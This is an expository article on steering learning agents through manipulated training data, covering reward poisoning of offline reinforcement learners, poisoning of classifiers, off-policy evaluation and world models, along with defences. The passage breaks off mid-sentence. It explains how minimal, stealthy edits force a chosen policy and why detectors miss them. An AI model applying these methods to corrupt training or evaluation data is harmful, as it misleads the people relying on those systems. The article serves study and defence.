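# Steering a learning agent by shaping the data it learns from

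## How one agent can plan around another's learning

Steering a learning agent means choosing the data, rewards or signals it sees so that its own learning leads it to behaviour that someone else chose in advance. Work on the subject comes from control theory, machine learning and game theory, and always involves two parties. The *steerer* can predict how the other party learns and designs what that party sees. The *learner* takes the data it receives at face value and uses it to compute a *policy*, a rule that gives its action in each situation.

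A steerer can be a teacher choosing exercises, a firm offering discounts, an attacker who has gained access to a log file, or a defender feeding false readings to an intruder. The mathematics is nearly the same in all four cases, though the motives differ greatly. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) study attacks in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, and they note that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent.

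The steerer leaves the learner's algorithm unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse designer whose robots come with a built-in adaptation routine. The designer can rearrange the warehouse but cannot change the routine, and so can improve the robots' behaviour only by working out how the routine will respond to each layout.

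### The general problem

Write $x$ for whatever the steerer controls: edited rewards, an added signal, a payment. Write $L(x)$ for the policy that the learner settles on after seeing $x$. The function $L$ is the *learning map*, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the *target policy*, the one the steerer wants. The steerer then solves

$$\min_{x}\; d(\hat\pi,\pi^\dagger) + c(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\pi \in L(x),\qquad L(x)=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi;x).$$

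Here $d$ measures how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is from the target, $c$ penalises the size of the intervention, and $J(\pi;x)$ is how good policy $\pi$ looks to a learner who has seen $x$. Because the constraint contains the learner's optimisation problem, this is a *bilevel problem*, with the steerer's problem as the upper level and the learner's as the lower.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, write the problem in almost this form, as the sum of an attacker's "risk" and "effort". Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, use the same form for a physical system under attack. Their penalty on the size of the intervention keeps it small and keeps the system near its normal operation during the deception. Without the penalty, a best intervention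 may not exist, because ever larger inputs could keep bringing the learner closer to the target.

Two variants are common. In one, the steerer accepts only the target policy, so it drops $d$, requires $\hat\pi=\pi^\dagger$, and minimises only the *perturbation size*, the distance between the manipulated input and the true one. In the other, the steerer has no particular policy in mind and cares only about its own payoff, which replaces $d$. This replacement can make an easy problem intractable.

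The best edit to a learner's data depends on how the edit's size is measured. Mei and Zhu took 101 yearly counts of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which fall by 0.1 days a year under ordinary regression, and looked for the smallest edit that would hide the warming trend. If size means the sum of squared changes, the best edit changes each count in proportion to that year's influence on the slope, so the early and late years change most. If size means the sum of absolute changes, the best edit alters only one year, and an auditor would need quite different tools to detect it.

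The steerer also has to know $L$, at least roughly. Mei and Zhu assume full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which they concede is a strong assumption. Fotiadis and colleagues assume less. Their defender knows what the intruder is trying to optimise but not which algorithm it uses, and this is enough when every competent algorithm reaches the same optimum. Even a steerer with perfect knowledge of $L$ cannot teach every target, since a learner that only returns linear rules will not learn a nonlinear one from any data.

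### A small example, and the trouble with ties

Suppose a learner has tried two actions, A and B, ten times each. A's rewards averaged 1.0 and B's averaged 0.6. The learner picks the action with the higher average, so it picks A. The steerer wants it to pick B and can edit the twenty recorded rewards.

Let $a$ be the amount by which the edit lowers A's average and $b$ the amount by which it raises B's. The steerer wants B to win by 0.1, so it needs

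$$0.6+b \;\ge\; (1.0-a)+0.1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a+b\ge 0.5.$$

The sum of squared changes needed to shift an average of ten numbers is smallest when all ten move by the same amount. The total for both actions is therefore $10a^2+10b^2$, which under the constraint is smallest at $a=b=0.25$. Each of A's rewards falls by 0.25 and each of B's rises by 0.25, so the averages become 0.75 and 0.85, and the learner picks B. The squared changes add up to $20\times 0.0625=1.25$, a Euclidean norm of about 1.12.

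With $n_A$ and $n_B$ trials, the same calculation gives a norm of $0.5\sqrt{n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)}$, and the rewards of the action with fewer trials shift more. An action with few trials can therefore be misrepresented with a small overall change to the data. If the learner has tried A ten times and B a thousand times, each of A's rewards falls by 0.495, while each of B's rises by only about 0.005.

Requiring B to win by 0.1 ensures that the problem has a solution. If B only had to come out strictly ahead, the steerer would need $a+b>0.4$. The norm of the changes could then get arbitrarily close to 0.89 but never reach it, because at 0.89 both averages equal 0.8 and the learner has no reason to prefer B. So there would be no smallest change. Ma and colleagues address the general form of this problem. The set of changes that make the learner strictly prefer the target excludes its boundary, so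 it may contain no minimum. They fix this by requiring the target to beat every alternative by a *margin* $\varepsilon>0$ in the learner's estimates. In the example, the margin raises the norm from 0.89 to 1.12, a quarter more.

Other authors handle ties by convention. Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, assume that the learner breaks ties by a fixed rule. Game theorists often assume that it breaks them in the steerer's favour, which restores a solution in theory. This is a strong assumption about an opponent, and it matters exactly where the steerer wants to be. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game in which the steerer's optimum is at the learner's point of indifference, so a slight error in one direction makes the learner switch and the steerer's payoff drop abruptly.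 A margin protects the steerer against this, and against small mistakes in its idea of $L$.

### Learners that act over time

Most of the learners in this literature choose sequences of actions, and two models cover nearly all of them.

In a *Markov decision process* the agent finds itself at each step in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$, collects a *reward* $R(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition* probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards: at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

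$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

and an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. A learner with a stored dataset typically estimates $R$ and $P$ from it and then solves this equation as if the estimates were true.

The two-action example is the special case with one state and $\gamma=0$. With more states, lowering the rewards in one state also lowers the Q-value of every action that leads there, so the steerer can change a choice by editing rewards that come several steps after it. The margin condition becomes $Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon$ for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the target action $\pi^\dagger(s)$.

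*Linear-quadratic control* suits machines better than grids and games. The state $s_t$ is a list of real numbers, such as an aircraft's pitch and speed, and the controller chooses an input $u_t$. The dynamics are linear, $s_{t+1}=As_t+Bu_t$, and the controller minimises a quadratic cost, the sum over time of $s_t^\top Qs_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. (The letters are traditional. This $Q$ and this $R$ are weight matrices and have nothing to do with Q-values or rewards.) The best input turns out to be a fixed linear function of the state, $u_t=Ks_t$. Engineers call $K$ the *feedback gain*, and it comes from

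$$K=-(R+B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top XA,$$

where the matrix $X$ solves the *Riccati equation*

$$X=Q+A^\top XA-A^\top XB(R+B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top XA.$$

The number $s^\top Xs$ is the total future cost of starting in state $s$, so the Riccati equation has the same role here as the Bellman equation above. With the controller running, the system follows $s_{t+1}=(A+BK)s_t$. This *closed loop* is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, when every eigenvalue of $A+BK$ has magnitude below 1. In continuous time, the eigenvalues must have negative real parts.

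A one-dimensional case shows what can go wrong. With $A=B=Q=R=1$, the Riccati equation reduces to $X^2=X+1$, so $X\approx1.62$, $K\approx-0.62$, and each step leaves 38% of any deviation. If falsified data leads the learner to estimate $A=0.5$, it computes $K\approx-0.27$, and the real system keeps 73% of a deviation at each step, so it corrects slowly but remains stable. Had the true $A$ been 1.5, the same gain would let deviations grow by 23% a step. That may suit a steerer who wants to wreck the plant, but one who owns it has to add stability to the constraints.

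### Solving it

Three families of methods turn a bilevel problem into something a computer can handle, and they differ in what they ask of the learner.

The oldest approach replaces the learner's optimisation with its optimality conditions, which gives the steerer an ordinary single-level problem. At the minimum of a smooth convex function the gradient is zero, and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this to constrained problems by adding a multiplier for each constraint. The two-action example already used this approach when it replaced "the learner picks the higher average" with $a+b\ge0.5$. Ma and colleagues apply it to whole Markov decision processes and get a convex program for the edited rewards. The approach requires that only the learner's optimum satisfy the conditions. For a non-convex learner, poor local solutions also satisfy them, so the steerer may end up planning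 around a policy that the learner would never choose. Inequality constraints add a further difficulty, because the solver has to work out for each one whether the constraint binds or its multiplier is zero.

Alternatively the steerer can differentiate through the learner's solution. Suppose the learner minimises a loss $\ell(x,\theta)$ over parameters $\theta$ and reaches $\theta^*(x)$, where $\nabla_\theta\ell=0$. That equation keeps holding as $x$ moves, so differentiating it gives the response of the learner:

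$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\ell\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta x}\ell .$$

If $f(x,\theta)$ is the steerer's objective, its full gradient is

$$\frac{df}{dx}=\nabla_xf+\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta f .$$

This is the *implicit gradient*, or hypergradient. A steerer who treated the learner as fixed would follow only the term $\nabla_xf$. The other term accounts for how the steerer changes what the learner will learn. Garrido-Merchán identifies this term as the difference between planning around another party's learning and merely moving at the same time.

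This method fails for the learner in the two-action example, which picks A until the averages cross and B afterwards. The derivative of its choice is zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it is undefined. Making the learner slightly random fixes this. Suppose it chooses B with the probability $p$ that maximises its average reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice. Then $p=1/(1+e^{(m_A-m_B)/\beta})$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two averages, and the implicit formula gives $dp/dm_B=p(1-p)/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and the original averages, $p$ is about 0.018 and the derivative is about 0.18. When the averages are level, the derivative is 2.5, so a small edit that raises $m_B$ increases $p$ about fourteen times as much there as at the start.

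Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object to using implicit gradients for reinforcement learners in general. The formula requires the learner to have a unique best response that varies smoothly. Authors usually ensure this by assuming a strongly convex loss, but the expected return of a policy is not convex in that way. The objection is right about the plain problem, but Kudo and colleagues make the method usable by adding the entropy term to the learner's objective, which makes the optimal policy unique for every $x$. They derive a hypergradient that the steerer can estimate from observed interactions alone, though the theory requires the learner to be a little random.

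Shen and colleagues themselves prefer to penalise the learner's suboptimality. The steerer treats the learner's policy as if it were its own variable, and pays for every departure from what the learner would really do:

$$\min_{x,\pi}\; f(x,\pi)+\lambda\left[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';x)-J(\pi;x)\right].$$

The bracket is the return that the learner would forgo by following $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a best response. If $f$ stays between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, they prove that $\lambda\ge C/\delta$ keeps this gap within $\delta$, plus a small term for inexact solving. For $C=1$ and a gap of 0.01, that means $\lambda=100$. A variant built on the Bellman equation needs $\lambda$ to grow only like $1/\sqrt\delta$, though it too requires a learner with some built-in randomness. In both versions, a policy within 0.01 of the learner's best may not be the learner's best, so the actual learner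 may choose a different policy unless the target beats every alternative by more than the gap.

The bracket is also hard to compute, because finding its maximum means solving the learner's whole problem. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) covers the closely related reformulation that requires a gap of exactly zero, and warns that the maximum contains all the nonconvexity and nonsmoothness of the bilevel problem and generally has no closed formula.

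### Why the general problem is hard

No reformulation removes the difficulty entirely. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) credits Robert Jeroslow with the first proof that they are NP-hard even when both levels are linear programs, which on their own are among the easiest optimisation problems. The difficulty comes from linking the two levels, because the learner jumps from one policy to another as $x$ changes, and each policy has its own region of inputs to search.

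The problem gets harder with richer functions. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that bilevel problems built from polynomials sit one level above NP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. A proposed answer to a problem in NP can be checked quickly, but checking a proposed $x$ here means establishing that the learner has no better reply than the one the steerer is counting on, which can itself be hard. In practice, *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) reports, people settle for reformulations and heuristics that do not guarantee a global optimum.

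These are worst cases, and a steerer can often avoid them by choosing the target in advance. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) study a steerer that adds limited, non-negative rewards to an agent's environment. If the steerer wants one particular policy, it can find the rewards with a linear program. If it wants whichever policy serves it best among those it can induce within the limit, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses an agent who passes a row of items and can take or leave each one. Taking item $i$ reduces the agent's reward by $c_i$ and is worth $v_i$ to the steerer, who must add a reward of $c_i$ to make the agent willing. Predicting the agent is trivial here, but choosing which items to reward under a fixed limit on total reward is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

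### Where the idea came from

The two roles go back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s analysed markets in which one firm, the leader, commits to a move and another, the follower, responds as best it can. Much of the literature still calls the steerer the leader and the learner the follower.

Zhang and Parkes applied the idea to sequential decisions and called it *policy teaching*. Their examples are gold stars for pupils and extra television time for a child who comes straight home. They also considered a steerer who does not know what the agent wants and has to narrow down the possibilities by offering incentives and watching the response. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended this approach to the case where the policy is specified in advance.

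Security researchers arrived at the same structure by studying *data poisoning*, the corruption of training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that draws its boundary between two classes from the few training points nearest to it. They gave an image of a handwritten digit the wrong label, then shifted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the trained classifier's error. They computed that direction by differentiating the classifier's optimality conditions. In the runs shown, adding this image to the training data raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets held only 100 images, so one image was about 1% of the data, and the attacker knew all of the data, an assumption they call generally unrealistic. Still, the image raised the error far more than a random wrong label did.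 The attacker aimed only to do damage and had no target policy.

The idea of a target model came with *machine teaching*, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Mei and Zhu combined this with the work on poisoning. One of their experiments used data on 1,600 wines with quality grades, and the attacker wanted the classifier to learn that quality depends on alcohol alone. Their optimised changes to the data achieved this with an effort of 370 on their scale, while a simple rule that moved each wine just far enough to fit the desired classifier needed 515.

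### Two neighbours that are not steering

A *test-time attack* changes how an agent behaves without changing the policy it has learned. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that has finished learning to play the video game Pong, and an attacker who alters pixels on the screen so that the agent misreads the position and moves down instead of up. The agent plays well again once the attacker stops, whereas a steered learner keeps following the target policy long after the steering ends.

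*Reward shaping* is easier to confuse with steering, because it too edits rewards before or during learning. Its purpose is to help an agent find the policy that was already optimal, only faster. Done carelessly it does something else: Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent learning to ride a bicycle whose extra rewards taught it to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the additions cancel in sequence,

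$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

so every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, and the best one stays best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the ranking of all the other policies survives as well. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: no other form of bonus is safe whatever the environment's transitions and original rewards happen to be.

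The theorem shows that potential-based bonuses are useless to a steerer. Such a bonus lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$, so even a large bonus leaves the gaps between actions unchanged. In the two-action example, it amounts to adding the same constant to all twenty rewards, and the learner still picks A.

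## Editing the rewards in a stored dataset

Some agents learn only from stored data, without interacting with the world. For example, a hospital that wants a treatment policy cannot experiment on its patients, so it uses its existing records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and anyone who can edit the records can influence what the agent learns. Ma and colleagues analyzed this case in 2019.

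The learner estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ by their observed frequencies in the $T$ records and the reward $\hat R(s,a)$ by the average recorded reward, then plans with these estimates. The steerer may replace the recorded rewards with any numbers but cannot change the states, actions or next states. This restriction greatly simplifies the problem because $\hat P$ does not depend on the rewards, so the steerer cannot change it.

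### The convex program

Let $r^0$ be the original rewards, $r$ the edited ones, and $n(s,a)$ the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. Write $V(s)$ for $Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$, the Q-value of the target action in state $s$. The steerer looks for the smallest edit under which the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ wins everywhere by the margin $\varepsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\;& \|r-r^0\|_\alpha\\
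\text{subject to}\;\;& \hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t,\\
& Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\hat R(s,a),\\
& V(s)\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The norm $\alpha$ is the steerer's choice: $\alpha=1$ adds up the absolute changes, and $\alpha=2$ gives the Euclidean norm.

The middle constraint is the Bellman equation with $V(s')$ in place of $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is not linear. The steerer can make this substitution because the target is fixed in advance and the margin constraint guarantees that the target action attains the maximum. Every constraint is then linear in $r$, $\hat R$ and $Q$, and a standard solver finds the global minimum of this bilevel problem.

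### Every target is reachable

A short construction proves that the program always has a solution. Set $Q(s,a)=\varepsilon$ for the target action in each state and $Q(s,a)=0$ for all the others. The margin holds, and the best value in every state is $\varepsilon$. Solving the Bellman equation backwards for the rewards then gives

$$\hat R(s,a)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon & \text{if } a=\pi^\dagger(s),\\ -\gamma\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

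With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the steerer would write 0.1 into every record of a target action and $-0.9$ into every other record. The construction does not use the original rewards, so it usually changes them much more than necessary. It works in any environment because, for fixed transitions and $\gamma<1$, every Q-table corresponds to exactly one table of rewards.

That correspondence needs a separate entry for each state and action. In larger problems, rewards are often modeled using features that many states share, so raising the reward of one action also raises the rewards of others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied such problems in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, for a steerer who alters rewards during live learning. They found that some targets can't be reached unless the total manipulation grows in proportion to the length of training, and that a convex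 program can identify these targets.

### How large the edit has to be

The size of the smallest edit depends mainly on how bad the target policy looks in the original data. Take the Q-values that the learner would compute from the unedited file. In each state $s$, let $V^0(s)$ be the Q-value of the target action and $B^0(s)$ the highest Q-value among the other actions, and define

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max\Big\{0,\;\varepsilon+\max_s\big[B^0(s)-V^0(s)\big]\Big\}.$$

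This is the largest gap that the steerer has to close in any state, margin included. Ma and colleagues prove that the smallest edit $r^*$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\Big(\min_{s,a}n(s,a)\Big)^{1/\alpha}\;\le\;\|r^*-r^0\|_\alpha\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

The upper bound comes from raising the Q-value of every target action by $\Delta/2$ and lowering all the others by $\Delta/2$, which satisfies the margin in every state. Each reward then has to change by at most $(1+\gamma)\Delta/2$, because the Q-value itself changes by $\Delta/2$ and the discounted value of the next state changes by at most $\gamma\Delta/2$. The last factor accounts for the $T$ records.

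The lower bound comes from the state with the largest gap. Closing that gap requires changing at least one of two Q-values by at least $\Delta/2$. If no average reward changes by more than $\delta$, no Q-value can change by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. So the steerer must shift the average reward of some state-action pair by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$, which means changing the rewards in that pair's records by at least that much on average.

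Both bounds are linear in $\Delta$, which the steerer can compute in advance from the clean data, but they can be far apart. In one example, the dataset has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move", with one record of each action in each state. The reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and $\gamma=0.9$. Staying forever has value 10, while moving once and then staying has value 9. The steerer wants the learner always to move, with a margin of 1, so $\Delta=10-9+1=2$. In the Euclidean norm, the lower bound is $\tfrac12\times0.1\times2\times1=0.1$ and the upper bound is $\tfrac12\times1.9\times2\times\sqrt4=3.8$.

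The solver swaps the rewards, so that staying gives a reward of 0 and moving gives 1. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the norm of the change is 2. Moving now has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9, which meets the margin exactly. The upper bound is 38 times the lower one in this example, and at least half of that gap on a logarithmic scale comes from the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=19$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 199, so the bounds are only a rough guide for a far-sighted learner.

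Ma and colleagues also applied ordinary reward shaping to the same dataset, using the optimal value of each state as the potential. This lowers all four rewards by 1. The change also has a norm of 2, but the learner still stays.

### Routes through a grid

Two larger tests use mazes in which the learner moves up, down, left or right. Each dataset has one record for every state and action, and the margin is 0.1. In the first maze, the reward is −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for a step onto a grey cell and +2 for reaching the goal. The steerer wanted the learner to take a shorter route to the goal across grey cells. An edit with a Euclidean norm of 2.64 achieved this, while the original rewards had a norm of 21.61. The solver raised rewards along the desired route and lowered them along the old one, with larger changes near the start.

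If the steerer instead minimises the sum of absolute changes, the solver alters only one record, raising the reward for "go up" at the goal by 3.27. The learner stays at the goal once it arrives, so it now expects an extra 3.27 at every later step, which is worth 32.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, for example. It therefore accepts two penalties of 10 on the way in order to arrive earlier. Someone who knows that the task ends at the goal might well notice a positive reward there, but checking the average size of the rewards would probably not reveal it.

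The second maze has a nearby goal that gives a reward of 1 and a more distant one that gives 2. Because each step subtracts 1, the learner goes to the nearer goal. An edit to the rewards with norm 0.38 made it go to the farther one, while the original rewards had norm 11.09.

### A learner that fits a quadratic cost

The same idea carries over to linear-quadratic control, with a restriction. The learner here estimates the dynamics $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares, and fits a cost function to the recorded rewards, which are the negative of the cost:

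$$\tfrac12 s^\top Qs+q^\top s+a^\top Ra+c .$$

The term $q^\top s$ allows the cost to have its minimum away from the origin, and the resulting policy is $Ks+k$, a feedback gain plus a constant. The learner also requires $Q$ to be positive semidefinite, so that the quadratic state term never lowers the cost, and $R$ to exceed a small positive multiple of the identity, so that control effort always adds to it.

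These requirements rule out many targets, even among linear policies. In one dimension with $A=B=1$, the best gain is

$$K=-\frac{\gamma X}{R+\gamma X},$$

where $X\ge0$ comes from the Riccati equation. Since $R>0$, $K$ always lies between $-1$ and 0. No edit to the rewards will teach this learner $K=0.5$, which pushes the system away from its resting point, or $K=-1.5$, which corrects by more than the whole deviation. A tabular learner accepts any reward for any action in any state, whereas a quadratic cost has only a few adjustable numbers. Ma and colleagues deal with this by having the steerer start from a cost function of its own and compute the target policy from that, using the learner's estimates of the dynamics.

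A second difficulty is computational. Fitting a cost under the conditions on $Q$ and $R$ is a semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices that must stay positive semidefinite), and it is nested inside the steerer's problem. Ma and colleagues replace this nested problem with a convex surrogate. They drop the conditions from the learner's fit and instead require the unrestricted fit to satisfy them. Their toy illustration is a learner that minimises $(a+3)^2$ over $a\ge0$, so it picks $a=0$. The surrogate requires the unrestricted minimiser, $a=-3$, to be non-negative, so it has no solution.

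So the surrogate excludes every edit that works only because the learner's conditions bind, and the edit it yields may be larger than necessary. But it can be solved to a global optimum, because the Riccati equation becomes linear in $X$, $Q$ and $R$ once the steerer fixes the target gain, just as the Bellman equation became linear once the target action replaced the maximum. A solution also exists whenever the target comes from a cost function that meets the learner's conditions.

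The test used a simulated vehicle with four state variables, its position and velocity in the plane. The learner had 400 records of the vehicle under random forces, and from the clean data it learned to drive to the origin. The steerer wanted it to stop at the point $(0,1)$ instead. An edit of norm 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, taught the learner the target policy to the precision reported. The edit hardly changed the feedback gain, but it raised the second component of the constant $k$ from about 0 to 1.35. At height 1, this constant upward force balances the downward force from the feedback, so the vehicle comes to rest there. Because the gain is nearly the same, the closed loop is about as stable as before.

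| Experiment | Edit, Euclidean norm | Original rewards, same norm | Ratio | Records changed when minimising absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 | 1.41 | 141% | not reported |
| Maze with one goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% | 1 |
| Maze with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% | 10 of 400 |

The ratios are a poor measure of stealth. Adding 100 to every recorded reward would leave the ranking of policies and the required edit unchanged, but make the original norm much larger and the ratio much smaller. The number of changed records is more useful to an auditor who can check some records against another source.

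All of these results assume that the steerer has the entire dataset and knows how the learner estimates the environment, including which transition estimate the learner will pick when several fit the data equally well. They also assume that the learner uses the edited rewards as given. In the tabular case, every action must also appear at least once in every state, which is true of few real datasets.

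### Corrupting the evaluation

An owner who wants to check a policy before using it may turn to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It is popular in medicine for the same reason that stored data is. But the evaluation often relies on the same kind of file as the training, so a steerer can target the evaluation instead of the policy.

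*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a bilevel problem, in which the steerer maximises the error in the estimated value of a given policy while the evaluator fits its model to the altered data. The steerer may alter only a small share of the records, each by no more than a set distance. The exact problem is intractable, so the paper approximates the effect of each change by how strongly that record influences the estimate. Corrupting 3–5% of the observed states produced errors above 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and above 100% in a standard control task. Errors that large could lead evaluators to approve a harmful policy or reject a good one.

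Lobo and colleagues compared five estimators and found large differences in robustness. Several of them use *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small errors in the estimated probabilities compound. The two most robust methods divide by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns or rewards. A more fragile one divides by the number of trajectories, so a single inflated weight directly inflates the result, which probably explains part of the difference. The weighted doubly robust estimator also divides by the sum of the weights, but it adds a fitted value function and was among the most fragile. The steerer in these tests knew the data, the policy and the method of evaluation, as Ma's steerer did.

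### Learned world models

Ma's learner keeps a table of transition frequencies. Current robotics systems often use a *world model* instead, which is a neural network that predicts the result of each action. These systems plan by simulating actions in the model. Developers pretrain the model on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on recordings from the place where the robot will work.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, study a steerer with access to the fine-tuning data. It changes the recorded next states and leaves the rewards alone. Write $P$ for the real environment, $P_\psi$ for the learned model and $J(P,\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $P$. The steerer chooses an altered dataset $\tilde D$ to solve

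$$\min_{\tilde D}\; J(P,\pi_\psi)+\lambda\,d(P_\psi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\psi=\text{Train}(\tilde D),\quad \pi_\psi\in\arg\max_\pi J(P_\psi,\pi),$$

with a cap on the share of records it may change. The learner picks the policy that does best in its model, and the steerer wants that same policy to do badly in reality. The penalty $\lambda\,d(P_\psi,P)$ keeps the model's predictions close to the truth, so that the damage is hard to spot. There is no target policy, only a low return.

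The problem is non-convex, and the steerer influences the agent through both training and planning. Hu and colleagues therefore split the problem into two searches, first for a harmful model close to the true one, then for data that would teach the agent that model. Their method lacks the guarantees of the tabular case. It may miss the best attack, and some harmful models turn out to be hard to teach through data.

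The main tests used a model pretrained on a million transitions and fine-tuned on 5,000, of which the steerer could alter 10%. The effect varied widely across twelve simulated tasks. The average return of a running dog fell by a quarter, from 637 to 478, while that of a running cheetah fell only from 838 to 806. On two tasks, a variant with random aims did more damage than the optimised one. Overwriting the dog's model directly would have cut its return to 270, so altering the data did less than half of the possible damage.

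Detection before training worked badly. On one task, a detector that compares recordings with a trusted model correctly told altered trajectories from clean ones 86% of the time when the steerer took little care, but 51% of the time at the main setting, where guessing gives 50%. Discarding the most suspicious records during training made the damage worse in a walking task, possibly because it removed clean records. There was more evidence of the attack after deployment, when the dog's model mispredicted real movements by 6.4% instead of 5.2%, but by then the robot is already acting on the model. Hu and colleagues mostly assume a steerer who knows the model's weights, and they find that a larger fine-tuning set weakens the attack if the number of altered records stays the same. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related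 problem, in which robot recordings that look safe mislead a world model and, through it, the policy trained on its output.

### A learner that reads the edit backwards

A learner that suspects manipulation can exploit the steerer's preference for small edits. The smallest edit that works gives the target policy exactly the margin it needs over the alternatives that had beaten it or come too close, and these exact margins are visible in the edited data. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use them to infer which original rewards could have produced the edited ones, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across those candidates.

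In the two-state example, the learner sees a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying. If it knows the margin, it can infer that the steerer may have raised the first reward and lowered the second by the same amount, so the true rewards could be $1-\beta$ for moving and $\beta$ for staying, for any $\beta\ge0$. A learner that moves more than half the time could do arbitrarily badly, because $\beta$ has no upper limit. One that moves exactly half the time gets an average of 0.5 per step whatever $\beta$ is, and no policy has a better guarantee. Under the true rewards, the optimal policy gets 1 per step and the steerer's target gets 0, so the learner recovers half of what it would lose by following the target.

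Banihashem and colleagues prove that, when the learner knows the margin, the defence policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the edited ones. If the learner does not know the margin, it can use an upper bound. In a four-state test with such a bound, the defence scored 0.03 under the true rewards, better than the target policy but well below the best policy's 0.34. The defence is weak because it assumes that the steerer makes the smallest possible edit. A steerer who expected this defence could make a slightly larger edit that gives the alternatives uneven margins, which would remove the pattern the learner relies on.

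### A learner that commits first

The learner can also be the Stackelberg leader. In a *Stackelberg prediction game*, it chooses and publishes a prediction rule, anticipating how the data provider will adjust its data in response. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) credits the formulation to Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in 2011. Spam filtering is the classic example. Another is an insurer whose customers distort their answers to get a lower quote. Because the provider acts after the rule is published, this approach protects against manipulated inputs to the finished rule but does not repair training data that someone has already altered.

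Suppose the learner predicts with $w^\top x$. A provider with true features $x$ wants the prediction to be $z$, and reports $\hat x$ to minimise

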